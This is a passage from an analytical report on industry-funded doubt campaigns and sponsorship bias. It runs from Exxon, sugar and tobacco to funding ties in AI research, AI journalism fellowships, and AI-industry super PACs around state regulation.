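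| Type of document | Took a position | Acknowledged human-caused warming | Expressed doubt only, after the allowance for early doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed papers | 47 of 72 | 83% | 2% |
| Internal documents | 20 of 32 | 80% | At most 5% (one document) |
| Advertorials | 26 of 36 | 12% | 81% |

Supran and Oreskes treated doubts about whether the planet was warming as reasonable up to 1990, and doubts about the human contribution as reasonable up to 1995, because the UN's climate panel had not reached those conclusions before then. This allowance makes a large difference to the results for the internal documents, all but two of which predate the panel's 1990 report. Without it, only 17 per cent of them simply acknowledged human-caused warming, while 61 per cent combined acknowledgement with doubt. These figures are weak support for the popular idea that Exxon's executives were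 privately certain. In a 1982 briefing, for example, Exxon said there was not yet unambiguous evidence of warming, but still gave a best estimate of 1.3 to 3.1 °C of warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide.

The peer-reviewed papers are a fairer comparison because many came out in the same years as the advertorials. In 1997, as governments prepared to negotiate the Kyoto climate treaty, Mobil called the science "too uncertain to mandate a plan of action" in an advertorial. Two years earlier, in an internal primer for an industry coalition, Mobil and its co-authors had judged the contrarians' arguments unconvincing. In 2000 ExxonMobil ran an advertorial titled "Unsettled Science", with a graph of past temperatures in the Sargasso Sea. Lloyd Keigwin, the oceanographer whose data it used, called this "very misleading" because one patch of the Atlantic does not represent the planet.

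ExxonMobil first defended itself by saying that its accusers had cherry-picked statements, and it invited the public to read all the documents. Supran and Oreskes took up the invitation. Their sample included the papers on the company's own list of publications, and 22 of the 32 internal documents were among those ExxonMobil had offered in its defence. They agreed with ExxonMobil that its scientists had followed the state of climate science and published their work, but objected to its advertising.

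In 2020 Vijay Swarup, an ExxonMobil vice president, published a more specific reply in the same journal. His comment alleged "at least two methodological flaws", as Inside Climate News reported in *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research*. He objected that the study covered less than 3 per cent of the available advertorials and blurred the distinction between Exxon and Mobil. Supran and Oreskes (2020) answered in *Reply to Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’* that at most 4 per cent of the companies' advertorials took any position on climate change, so the relevant set was bound to be small. They had since examined 1,448 advertisements and found the same pattern.

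The objection about the two companies was stronger, because what Exxon's scientists knew in 1982 does not show that Mobil was dishonest in 1997. In response, Supran and Oreskes cited a 1983 Mobil report that noted "considerable scientific uncertainty" but also described possible warming of 1.7 to 3.3 °C and flooding of coastal cities. The report also warned that public concern might lead to restrictions on fossil fuels. This shows that Mobil knew about the risk and the threat to its business, though again not that the company was certain.

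Both sides had sponsors. Swarup relied on a critique that ExxonMobil had hired the academic Kimberly Neuendorf to write, and his comment did not disclose the payment. The original study received money from the Rockefeller Family Fund, which had publicly condemned ExxonMobil's climate record. Supran and Oreskes disclosed this funding, and other researchers can check their coding against the documents.

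In 2023 Supran, Oreskes and the climate scientist Stefan Rahmstorf compared the global warming projections that Exxon and ExxonMobil scientists had reported between 1977 and 2003, including some made by outside researchers, with the temperatures that followed. Depending on the method, between 63 and 83 per cent of the projections were accurate, and the average projection was about 0.2 °C of warming per decade. Supran told the Senate Budget Committee that the company's scientists had predicted warming with "shocking skill and accuracy". Nobody at Exxon in 1982 could have known how accurate the projections would be, but they agreed closely with independent academic models at the time, so managers had little reason to think their scientists were mistaken. ExxonMobil responded that those who claim "Exxon knew" are wrong in their conclusions.

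### Sugar

In 1967 three Harvard nutrition researchers published a two-part review of diet and heart disease in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They concluded that there was "no doubt" that the only dietary change needed to prevent heart disease was to eat less cholesterol and replace saturated fat with polyunsaturated fat. In 2016 Kearns and two colleagues revealed in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that the Sugar Research Foundation, an industry body, had paid the Harvard team $6,500 for the review, about $50,000 in 2016 money. The foundation had also set the review's aim, supplied articles and seen drafts, but the published review did not mention its role.

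The historians David Merritt Johns and Gerald Oppenheimer disputed that the same episode was a conspiracy. CUNY SPH's *Researchers challenge claims that sugar industry shifted blame to fat* (2018) sets out their case, which depends largely on the order of events. The Harvard team had just finished a study in which saturated fat raised cholesterol and sugar had little effect. The dairy industry had paid for that study and disliked the result. The sugar industry learned of the findings only afterwards, and then paid the team to write about them at greater length. The American Heart Association had already advised people to limit saturated fat, and journals did not yet require authors to disclose their funders. Johns has said that he never took money from the sugar industry (Johns (2023), in *Science AMA Series*).

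Kearns, Schmidt and Apollonio replied in *The sugar industry's influence on policy* (2018) that the reviewers had applied a double standard, criticising studies that implicated sugar more harshly than those that implicated fat. They also denied having concluded that the review meaningfully changed dietary science or policy. However, the UCSF press release had quoted Kearns as saying that the review helped shape public opinion and scientists' views. Johns and Oppenheimer pointed out that members of her team had made similar claims to journalists, and that nobody had shown the review would have been different without the industry's money.

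The historians have the stronger argument on that last point. The Harvard team already held the view that the sugar industry wanted to promote, and had recently published results that its previous sponsor didn't like. But a sponsor can affect a debate without changing any scientist's mind, by choosing which sincere scientists to pay. Kearns has better evidence of misconduct from a later episode. In the 1970s the foundation stopped funding research after preliminary results strengthened the case against sugar, and it did not disclose those results.

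### The methods in common

The documents describe similar methods, although few campaigns used all of them. Sponsors usually began by funding research, as Hill's committee did. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) examines how industry lawyers helped choose the projects. A lawyer preparing for a trial has reason to prefer studies of other possible causes of lung cancer. Each of these studies may be sound and still mislead the public if the sponsor funds little else. Whether funded studies generally reach conclusions that favour their sponsors' interests is a separate, statistical question.

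Sponsors then asked for more certainty. In Panzer's account, the tobacco strategy included calling for objective research as the only way to settle the health question, and Mobil used advertorials to ask for more fact-finding before governments acted. Scientists often ask for more research too, but the demand becomes suspect when the people making it never say what evidence would satisfy them, or when their own experts have already told them the evidence is good.

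A company's own spokesman is easy to dismiss, so sponsors looked for people with independent credentials. The API planners wanted scientists who were new to the debate. *British American Tobacco ghost-wrote reports on tobacco advertising bans* describes how J. J. Boddewyn produced reports for an advertising association in 1983 and 1986 without disclosing his tobacco connections. Philip Morris later considered paying him $6,000 for a report that would, among other things, rebut claims that Marlboro's marketing targeted children. In the 1970s the sugar company Amstar recruited an advisory council to help it answer attacks on sugar. *In defense of sugar* records that one member was Fredrick Stare, the senior author of the 1967 review.

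Front groups served a similar purpose for political opposition. A front group is an organisation that claims to be independent but serves an undisclosed or little-known sponsor. In 1994 the tobacco company RJ Reynolds created one called Get Government Off Our Back to fight federal tobacco regulation. Apollonio and Bero (2007), in *The Creation of Industry Front Groups*, found that the company attracted public and legislative support by keeping its role secret. The group's name did not mention cigarettes, so people could join out of a general dislike of regulation.

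Sponsors also used the press's norm of balance. In 1955 tobacco representatives met the broadcaster Edward R. Murrow and his staff, and his two programmes on smoking and lung cancer presented both sides. The meeting may have made little difference, since Murrow's team might have balanced the programmes anyway. In 1968 a Hill and Knowlton executive advised an industry magazine that the most important stories were those that cast doubt on smoking as a cause of disease, with headlines such as "Controversy!" (ColdType's *Issue 139* (2017)). If editors believe that a subject is controversial, the norm encourages them to present both sides, so sponsors need to do less to get their view covered.

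Finally, sponsors changed the subject from health or climate to freedom or jobs. Panzer wrote of defending the right to smoke, and Mobil warned in 1997 that climate policy could plunge economies into turmoil. *Hiding in the Shadows* reports that when Massachusetts proposed to make cigarette makers disclose their ingredients, Philip Morris polled the public to learn which other industries it could most effectively bring into the dispute. Arguments about freedom or jobs are often legitimate, and they also help sponsors because no scientific finding can refute them.

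Tobacco companies also offered voluntary agreements in place of laws. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* cites a 1989 planning document, written for a large company in Britain, which shows that the industry knew its agreements on marketing and labelling did not work. The industry promoted them to prevent binding rules and gain credibility with governments.

Charities and campaign groups also fund research, form coalitions and court the press, so using these methods is poor evidence of dishonesty on its own. The European Environment Agency expects companies to use them more than such groups do, because the methods are expensive. The case against the tobacco companies was so strong because they also hid their sponsorship and contradicted what their own staff had told them.

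### Merchants of Doubt

Historians of science Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway argued in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010) that some of the same people took these methods from one issue to another. Their central figure is Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the US National Academy of Sciences. From 1979 he helped RJ Reynolds distribute about $45 million for medical research. In 1984 he co-founded the George C. Marshall Institute, which first defended President Reagan's missile defence programme and later challenged climate science. Another physicist, Fred Singer, disputed the official findings on acid rain, the ozone layer, second-hand smoke and global warming.

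Oreskes and Conway thought these men were motivated by more than money. The men had built their careers during the Cold War and saw environmental regulation as a step towards socialism. If that is right, a dissenter can be sincere and still be useful to a company that only wants delay. Evidence that a company paid for a campaign therefore does not show that everyone who took part was lying.

Some critics have disputed particular episodes. Oreskes and Conway accuse William Nierenberg, another founder of the Marshall Institute, of playing down the danger in a 1983 National Academy report on climate change that he chaired. His son Nicolas and two co-authors went through the records and argued that the report reflected what most of the experts involved thought at the time. Nicolas has an obvious interest in defending his father, but the article appeared in a scholarly journal and cites documents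 that others can check. The sociologist Reiner Grundmann accepted much of the research but found the story too black and white, with too little attention to other reasons governments fail to act on what scientists tell them.

Which industry learned from which is also disputed. *The sugar industry's efforts to manipulate research on fluoride effectiveness and toxicity* argues that the sugar industry invented many of the methods and passed them to tobacco. One link is Robert Hockett, who worked for the Sugar Research Foundation before joining the tobacco industry's research committee. A career like his is good evidence that people carried methods between industries, and much stronger evidence than similar tactics alone, because any company facing costly regulation might think of funding friendly research on its own.

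### Knowledge, intent and effect

Historians can establish from internal documents what companies knew and intended, but seldom whether the public believed their message. The estimate of 43 million people for the "Frank Statement" counts the readers it might have reached, some of whom surely skipped it. Public relations firms also have a reason to exaggerate their success, since they often report it in memos to the clients who pay them.

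Even the 2006 ruling leaves this question open. The government's case rested on mail and wire fraud, which require a court to find a scheme to deceive but not that anyone was deceived. In other lawsuits, cigarette makers have argued that everyone always knew smoking was harmful, so smokers have only themselves to blame. The Stanford historian Robert Proctor called this an attempt to rewrite history, according to Medical Xpress' *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says* (2007). The argument fits badly with the money the same companies spent on reassuring smokers, but that spending shows only that they expected reassurance to work.

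Company documents can sometimes establish that a company's tactics affected an institution. Landman and Glantz (2009) describe how tactics designed by Philip Morris, which the company called "sand in the gears", delayed a US government assessment of second-hand smoke by two and a half years. Such a delay may matter a great deal for public health even if no member of the public changes their mind.

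No comparable archive exists for AI companies. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made some of the founders' emails public, but these mostly concern money and control. The lack of an archive reveals little about how the companies have behaved, because the time it takes for internal documents to come out varies widely. The press had the API plan within weeks, while the tobacco industry's files stayed private for some forty years after the meeting at the Plaza. For now, researchers have to rely mainly on financial disclosures, lobbying records and public statements. These sources often show who paid for a message but seldom whether the payer believed it.

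## Who pays for research, advocacy and journalism

Researchers have long used financial disclosures and grant records to look for sponsorship bias, the tendency of funded research to reach conclusions that suit the funder. They identify which scientists, campaign groups or reporters have a sponsor, then compare their work with what others write on the same subject. Health researchers have made this comparison many times. Most of the evidence on AI only identifies who has a sponsor and does not test whether sponsorship affects content.

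### Sponsors and conclusions in health research

In the 1980s and early 1990s, review articles disagreed about whether other people's cigarette smoke is harmful. In *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, Barnes and Bero (1998) collected 106 reviews and had two assessors rate their quality without knowing who had written them. Thirty-nine reviews concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, and 29 of those were by authors who had taken tobacco industry money or joined in activities the industry sponsored. Once Barnes and Bero allowed for these ties, nothing else they measured predicted a review's conclusion, including its quality, topic, year of publication and whether it had been peer reviewed.

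They reported an odds ratio of 88.4, meaning that the odds of finding no harm were 88.4 times as high for authors with ties as for independent authors. Odds compare how often something happens with how often it doesn't. If 10 in 100 independent reviews found no harm, the odds would be 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by 88.4 gives almost 10 to 1, or about 91 reviews in 100, so authors with ties would be about nine times as likely to find no harm, not 88 times. The estimate is very imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 16.4 to 476.5, but even the lowest value would raise 10 reviews in 100 to about 65.

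Bes-Rastrollo, Schulze and colleagues (2013), in *Financial Conflicts of Interest and Reporting Bias*, found a similar pattern for sugary drinks. They examined 17 systematic reviews of whether the drinks cause weight gain. These gave 18 conclusions, because one review reached different conclusions for adults and children. Two researchers classified the conclusions without knowing who had funded the work. Five of the six conclusions from authors with declared ties to the food industry were that no link had been established, compared with two of the other 12. Authors with ties were therefore five times as likely to reach that conclusion, though with so few reviews the true ratio could be anywhere from 1.3 to 19.

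Four of those five reviews called the evidence inconclusive or criticised its methods, and only one reported an association close to zero. This resembles the tobacco industry's strategy of creating doubt without denying the danger, but an honest and cautious reviewer might write the same thing. The six conclusions are also not fully independent, because one researcher was the first author of two of the reviews. Bes-Rastrollo and colleagues acknowledged that the bias might instead lie with academics without industry money, who can have prejudices of their own. They thought this less likely, partly because the two largest and best trials in children supported the link.

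Research on artificial sweeteners provides a useful check because competitors who would gain from unfavourable findings funded some of it. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* compares reviews of how sweeteners affect weight. Three of the four reviews funded by the sweetener industry had favourable results, compared with one of the 23 without industry funding. All four reviews funded by competing industries reached unfavourable conclusions. Greater scepticism among industry scientists would not by itself explain why conclusions varied with the sponsor's interests. However, 15 of the 23 reviews without industry funding had favourable conclusions even though only one had favourable results, so authors apparently go beyond their evidence without a sponsor too.

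Authors had also failed to disclose financial conflicts of interest in 13 of the 31 sweetener reviews, so a study that relies on declarations, as Bes-Rastrollo's did, may put some funded authors in the wrong group. The sweetener researchers counted undisclosed conflicts too. The final figures, in *Correction* (Mandrioli, Kearns and Bero, 2020), were 18 favourable conclusions in the 22 reviews by authors with conflicts and one in the nine reviews by authors without them.

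By far the largest body of evidence concerns medicines and medical devices. In 2017 Lundh and colleagues updated *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* for Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical research. The review combines 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies with others. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 60 in 100 independent studies had favourable results and conclusions, about 76 in 100 sponsored studies would have favourable results and 80 favourable conclusions. This difference is much smaller than in the passive smoking reviews, perhaps because running a drug trial involves less judgement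 than reviewing other people's work.

Cochrane found that sponsored studies matched independent ones on most standard measures of quality, so carelessness doesn't explain the difference. Sponsored studies were also more likely to have adequate blinding, which stops the people involved from knowing who received which treatment. But a sponsor can choose a flattering question or design, leave out unwelcome results, or give the findings a favourable spin, as Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) explains. For example, a company might run an excellent trial against a weak rival drug. Lisa Bero, the senior author, called the review "definitive evidence" of bias, but the review graded the quality of the evidence as moderate for the results and low for the conclusions. Bero also co-wrote the passive smoking and sweetener studies, so these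 findings are less independent of one another than they appear.

The pattern has continued in recent trials. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92 per cent of trials funded by industry alone and 80 per cent of those with mixed funding.

### Selection and influence

A sponsor can influence what researchers conclude, or select researchers who already hold the view it wants. In either case, the researchers it funds will be more likely than others to reach conclusions it favours. For example, suppose that 50 of 100 advocacy groups say the climate changes in natural cycles. An oil company funds 40 of those 50, and 10 of the other groups because it likes their views on tax. Then 80 per cent of the funded groups hold this view of the climate, compared with 20 per cent of the unfunded ones, even though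 the funding changed no group's position.

To show influence, researchers need evidence from before the payment, a comparison with similar people who narrowly missed out on it, or documents that reveal the sponsor's control. Barnes, Glantz and Hammond (2007) describe a case of sponsor control in *Environmental Tobacco Smoke*. (This is a different Barnes from the one who counted the reviews.) By their account, RJ Reynolds originated the "16 Cities Study" as part of the tobacco industry's plan to block a US workplace standard on second-hand smoke, and substantially controlled the research throughout. The published analysis combined workplaces that restricted smoking with workplaces that did not, which made exposure at work look low compared with exposure at home. The three argue that a proper analysis of the same data supports the opposite policy, since smoke-free workplaces would halve the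 total exposure of people who live with smokers.

Selection alone can still distort a debate, as the sugar case suggested. In the example above, suppose each group publishes one article a month without the company's money and three with it. The groups that blame natural cycles then produce 130 of the 200 articles, raising their share from 50 to 65 per cent. A reader who judges opinion by the number of articles will think the evidence for natural cycles has grown stronger, though nobody has changed their mind. The difference between selection and influence matters a great deal when someone accuses an author of dishonesty, but much less when a reader wants to know whether the published articles are a fair sample of informed opinion.

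### Climate advocacy

In 2014 the sociologist Robert Brulle added up the income of 91 American organisations that opposed action on climate change. Critics objected that most of this income went to other work. A think tank that campaigns on taxes, schools and defence might publish only a few papers a year on climate, yet its whole income counted towards the total. The total therefore indicates the organisations' size and resources, but it is a poor measure of what they spent on casting doubt on climate science. Anyone who adds up the budgets of groups that warn about AI, or of groups that oppose regulating it, could make the same mistake.

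*Corporate funding and ideological polarization about climate change* (Farrell, 2015) examined what such organisations wrote about climate change from 1993 to 2013, including policy statements, press releases and blog articles. Common Dreams (2015) reported that the texts came from 164 organisations and contained more than 39 million words. Farrell used a computer to sort them by theme, then compared groups with and without corporate money. The idea that climate change is cyclical grew more dominant among corporate-funded groups, according to the World Economic Forum (2015). These groups also tended to coordinate their messages, according to the blog post *Scientific Consensus and Corporate Influence* (2015), while Farrell found no such coordination among the rest.

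Farrell's study is better evidence than Brulle's on whether funding and content are correlated, because Farrell measured both. He concluded that corporate funding influences what the groups say. That is plausible, but the main funders, ExxonMobil and the Koch family foundations, had good reason to choose groups that were already useful to them. Well-connected groups may also find it easier to raise money and to coordinate. Stronger evidence of influence would be that a group changed its arguments soon after its first grant, while comparable groups that received nothing did not.

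### Technology companies and AI research

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), the best-known comparison between the tobacco and technology industries, argues that both increased their funding of universities when public opinion turned against them and regulation became more likely. To measure these ties, Abdalla and Abdalla checked whether computer science professors at the University of Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley had received grants or awards from any of 14 large companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, at any point in their careers.

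| Professors | Received company money, of those with known funding | Received company money, of all professors |
|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 of 149 (52%) | 29% |
| Working on AI | 48 of 83 (58%) | 36% |
| At least one paper on AI ethics | 19 of 33 (58%) | 39% |

The percentages in the middle column may be too high, since professors who publish a full list of their funding may differ from those who don't. The table also gives little sign that companies sought out ethicists in particular, since among professors with known funding, those who wrote about AI ethics were no more likely to have company money than those who worked on AI in general. When Abdalla and Abdalla added past jobs and funding during graduate study, the number of ethics authors with some financial link rose to 32 of 33. That category is very broad, because it includes a professor who interned at a company as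 a student and has since become a critic of it.

Abdalla and Abdalla found that 10 of 17 position papers in *Nature* and *Science* on the ethics or social effects of AI had at least one author with a past or present financial link to the companies. They did not check whether those 10 papers were more favourable to the companies than the other seven. Their other counts also document ties without testing whether they affected content.

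According to leaked documents, Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their research and to consult its policy and public relations teams on certain topics. This is some evidence of pressure on employees, but not on professors with Google grants. Google itself has treated funding as a reason for distrust, questioning work by a group called Campaign for Accountability because Oracle, a rival with an interest in hurting Google, had paid for it.

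Abdalla and Abdalla said they chose the tobacco comparison partly for the "negative gut reaction" it provokes, because colleagues had been unable to see how funding could sway research. This is framing in Entman's sense, and it could lead readers to think they had shown more than they had. They acknowledged that the comparison is imperfect, since people generally think technology companies have done more good than harm, and the damage done by an algorithm is harder to identify than a death from smoking. They did not claim that the companies intended to influence academics, because no lawsuit has produced the documents that would prove it.

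More recent studies use far larger samples. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) analysed about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share that acknowledged industry funding rose from 4 per cent in 2016 to 11 per cent in 2020, then fell to 9 per cent in 2022, the last year covered. These are minimum figures, because they count only the funding that authors acknowledged. Among papers from 2018 to 2022, 12 per cent of those with industry funding were highly cited, compared with 4 per cent of those with other funding and 2 per cent of those with none. Industry funding may bring papers more attention, but companies may also be good at finding talented researchers. The study did not measure whether industry-funded papers were more reassuring about AI.

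A study of social media research comes closer to testing content. Three of the four companies it covers (Google, Meta and Microsoft) also develop AI. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers from leading journals. About half had an author with a recent tie to a platform company through funding, employment or collaboration with its staff, but only 20 per cent of the 295 papers revealed a tie to readers. Of 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42 per cent had ties that should have been disclosed under the journals' rules. Editors with recent ties of their own handled about a third of the papers that had an academic editor, and none of the published papers mentioned those editors' ties.

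Bak-Coleman and colleagues then sorted the papers into five subjects. Industry ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms work. They were about as common as expected in research on mental health, political behaviour and social networks. This pattern fits the team's suspicion that companies may prefer research that blames users to research that blames their products. But the companies may have paid for misinformation research because politicians were pressing them about false news at the time. The team accepts that it cannot prove the companies redirected research. It tested only the choice of subject, which companies could use to affect public understanding even if they didn't change any paper's conclusions.

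Outside researchers also depend on technology companies for access to data and systems. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) notes that the companies regulators might restrict also control the data scientists need to assess their products. A tobacco researcher could buy cigarettes in a shop, but someone studying how an AI company's internal systems behave needs the company's permission. Researchers may therefore avoid offending a company even if it has never funded them.

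In interviews for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), several experts on AI safety and ethics questioned the rigour and neutrality of research by AI companies. A policy manager at a non-profit objected to the assumption that company scientists must know best because they are the best scientists. Another interviewee thought that the AI safety community was prejudiced against traditional academia. The interviews recorded opinions about bias but did not measure it.

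The small gap in Field's survey between industry and academic views of catastrophic risk is also a weak test, because people who are relaxed about AI are probably more willing to work for an AI company. An equivalent of the passive smoking study would have assessors classify the conclusions of published papers about AI risk without seeing the authors' names, then compare the results by funder. The studies of AI research by Abdalla and Abdalla and by Gnewuch and Ruas did the groundwork for such a test but did not carry it out.

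### Philanthropic money and the warnings about AI

Much of the money behind warnings about AI comes from donors who say they are worried about it. The most prominent is Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, which was set up to manage the fortunes of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has supported research on AI safety, policy fellowships and journalism. In *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (2025), Max Tani of the news site Semafor cited a Politico report that Open Philanthropy had "effectively created" the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Horizon had funded fellows who worked on AI in Democratic senators' offices.

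Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of alarmist coverage of AI, is among those who say that the press overlooks who funds the warnings. The complaint has some force, since a reporter who mentions that a chip maker paid for a reassuring study should also mention that a foundation worried about extinction paid for an alarming one. The usual reply is that charitable donors don't profit from regulation the way a cigarette company profits from delay. That is a real difference, but donors can have strong beliefs that affect whom they fund, and Tani describes Open Philanthropy as having ties to Anthropic, an AI company with commercial interests.

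The health studies are only a partial guide here, since they mostly concern sponsors with a product to sell. Open Philanthropy funded the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration on AI, which barely moved the sceptics, a result that did not especially favour the funder's outlook. A single example cannot show that philanthropic money has no effect, though.

The sharpest dispute has been over journalism. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, founded in 2022, pays early-career reporters to cover AI at established newsrooms, which have included Bloomberg, *Time*, The Verge and the *Los Angeles Times*. Coefficient Giving is one of several non-profits that support it. In autumn 2025 a Tarbell fellow at NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against non-profits that criticised it. One of the groups in the story, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns on AI risks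 and partly funds Tarbell. OpenAI complained to NBC. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reports that the company objected to who had paid the reporter, not to the reporting itself. NBC added a disclosure to the article.

Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, told Semafor that the centre never directs coverage, assignments or angles, and accused OpenAI of trying to discredit reporting it could not fault. Naina Bajekal, a spokeswoman for Coefficient Giving and a former executive editor of *Time*, said the foundation had no part in coverage decisions. People at three of the host companies confirmed that the fellows answer to the newsroom's editors. Tani added that fellows had also written positive stories about AI and critical ones about Anthropic. He still thought editors should be wary of reporters paid by an outside organisation with a point of view, given how little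 the public trusts the press. Semafor had briefly hosted a fellow itself but ended the arrangement before publishing any of that person's work.

These replies deal well with the charge that donors dictate stories, but the choice of which reporters to fund could still affect coverage. Tarbell says it judges applicants on "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment", according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. Even that standard might favour worried reporters, if journalists who know more about AI safety are also more concerned, as was the case among Field's respondents. The fellowships may also have an agenda-setting effect, even when every article is fair, because a newsroom with an extra AI reporter will probably publish more about AI.

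Tani's report and the Examiner's criticism document the funding, but neither compares the fellows' articles with anyone else's. A proper test would have coders classify articles on AI without seeing the bylines, then compare the fellows' articles with those of colleagues on the same beat. Comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place would also help separate the effect of the fellowship from the views fellows already held.

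### Publishers' deals with AI companies

AI companies pay news organisations too. OpenAI has signed licensing agreements that let it use publishers' articles, while *The New York Times* and eight newspapers owned by Alden Global Capital are suing it over copyright. Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026) describes these arrangements and ends by disclosing that OpenAI has access to part of Axios' archive and has helped pay for its expansion into several cities. Like Tarbell's host newsrooms, Axios says it has editorial independence.

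Other payments support newsrooms' use of AI. In 2023 OpenAI announced a $5 million partnership with the American Journalism Project, which later funded experiments with AI at 13 non-profit newsrooms, according to Nieman Lab (2024). In 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft backed a programme run by the Lenfest Institute, a journalism charity, with $5 million in grants and another $5 million in credits for their products. Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft fund $10M Lenfest Institute AI local news project* (2024) reported that each of the first five organisations, including *The Seattle Times* and *The Philadelphia Inquirer*, would receive $500,000 to employ an AI fellow for two years. A newsroom can join the programme without taking the companies' money. ProPublica says that the Lenfest Institute and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation pay for its fellows.

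The Lenfest fellows mostly build tools and help with the business, whereas Tarbell's write news stories, so Tarbell's money goes more directly into what readers see. But licensing deals involve a news organisation's owners, who may have more power over its future than a junior reporter does. A publisher that depends on OpenAI's payments may hesitate to criticise the company, and publishers have long faced a similar conflict with their advertisers. A publisher that is suing OpenAI, however, could benefit if readers come to think badly of the company.

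Axios, Nieman Lab and ProPublica describe these deals but do not test their effect on coverage. The deals are fairly well suited to such a test because publishers signed them at different times and often with only one AI company. A researcher could compare a newspaper's coverage of OpenAI before and after its agreement, using its coverage of rival companies over the same months to account for changes in the news. If the newspaper became gentler towards OpenAI alone, and newspapers without a deal did not, selection would be a much less convincing explanation.

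## How the AI industry and its critics have campaigned since 2023

The evidence on these campaigns comes from election filings, Google's and Meta's public advertising archives, and reporters' investigations, and its strength varies widely. A claim is documented if a filing, an advertisement or a statement from the person or group it concerns confirms it. It is inferred if confirmed facts suggest but don't prove it, and alleged if it rests mainly on an accuser's word.

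### The fight over SB 1047

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to write safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, such as an attack with mass casualties. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator warned that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee how someone might misuse a model. Early versions would have made developers certify their safety measures under penalty of perjury. But perjury requires knowingly lying, so a developer who honestly failed to foresee a misuse would not have committed a crime. Lawmakers removed the perjury clause in August 2024.

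The record shows that opponents made the claim and that it was misleading, but one can at most infer that they knew it was. They also had better arguments, especially about models that anyone can download and alter. A developer cannot control what strangers do with such a model and might reasonably fear being held liable for it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. AI companies had already split over the bill. OpenAI opposed it and asked for federal rules, while Anthropic requested changes and then said the benefits probably outweighed the drawbacks.

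### The Leading the Future network

In August 2025 opponents of state AI laws launched Leading the Future, a super PAC. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on US elections if it does not coordinate with candidates, but it must name its donors. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) used Federal Election Commission filings to show that Leading the Future had received $125 million from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's founders. The Brockmans gave $25 million of this, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026), and the other $100 million is tied to Andreessen Horowitz, which owns a large stake in OpenAI.

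Leading the Future passes most of its money to two other super PACs. Think Big appeals to Democratic voters and American Mission to Republicans, and each had received about $20 million by late October 2026. Leading the Future (2025) named both groups as part of its network when it announced their first advertisements, and said it supported candidates who would bring in a consistent national framework for AI.

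The people who run the network brought experience from an earlier campaign. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* reports that Zac Moffatt, one of the network's two leaders, co-founded the Republican consulting firm Targeted Victory. The other, Josh Vlasto, is a spokesman for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Several other people in the network came from Targeted Victory. Like Robert Hockett's move from sugar to tobacco, their careers are good evidence that methods spread between industries.

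The network also includes Build American AI, a 501(c)(4), which is a type of US non-profit that may campaign on issues without naming its donors. When it launched, Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* reported that it planned to spend at least $10 million on advertising by the following spring. Leading the Future had given it $500,000 by the end of 2025. By August 2026, Build American AI held about $50 million in cash. At least three quarters of that probably came from donors the public cannot identify, because Leading the Future had paid out only about $12 million in total by late October, excluding its transfers to Think Big and American Mission.

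OpenAI's role is disputed. The company says it has no affiliation with Leading the Future or Build American AI and has given them no money, and that the Brockmans donated personally. Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the industry, argues against taking this at face value. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, joined early conversations about the need for such a group and helped set it up, though he says he is not involved in running it. Brockman has said his political donations serve OpenAI's mission. In June 2026, Nathan Leamer, the head of Build American AI, referred to OpenAI as a funder in a text message to a reporter, which OpenAI contradicted. The Brockmans' donations and Lehane's early role are documented, but the claim that OpenAI itself funded the groups remains an allegation.

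Birnbaum (2026) reported that the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog, had accused American Mission and Think Big of hiding who was really being paid by sending more than 90 per cent of their spending through newly formed Delaware companies with no public presence. If the watchdog is right, super PACs can conceal which agencies and firms did the work, even though they must report their spending.

### Advertisements that leave out AI

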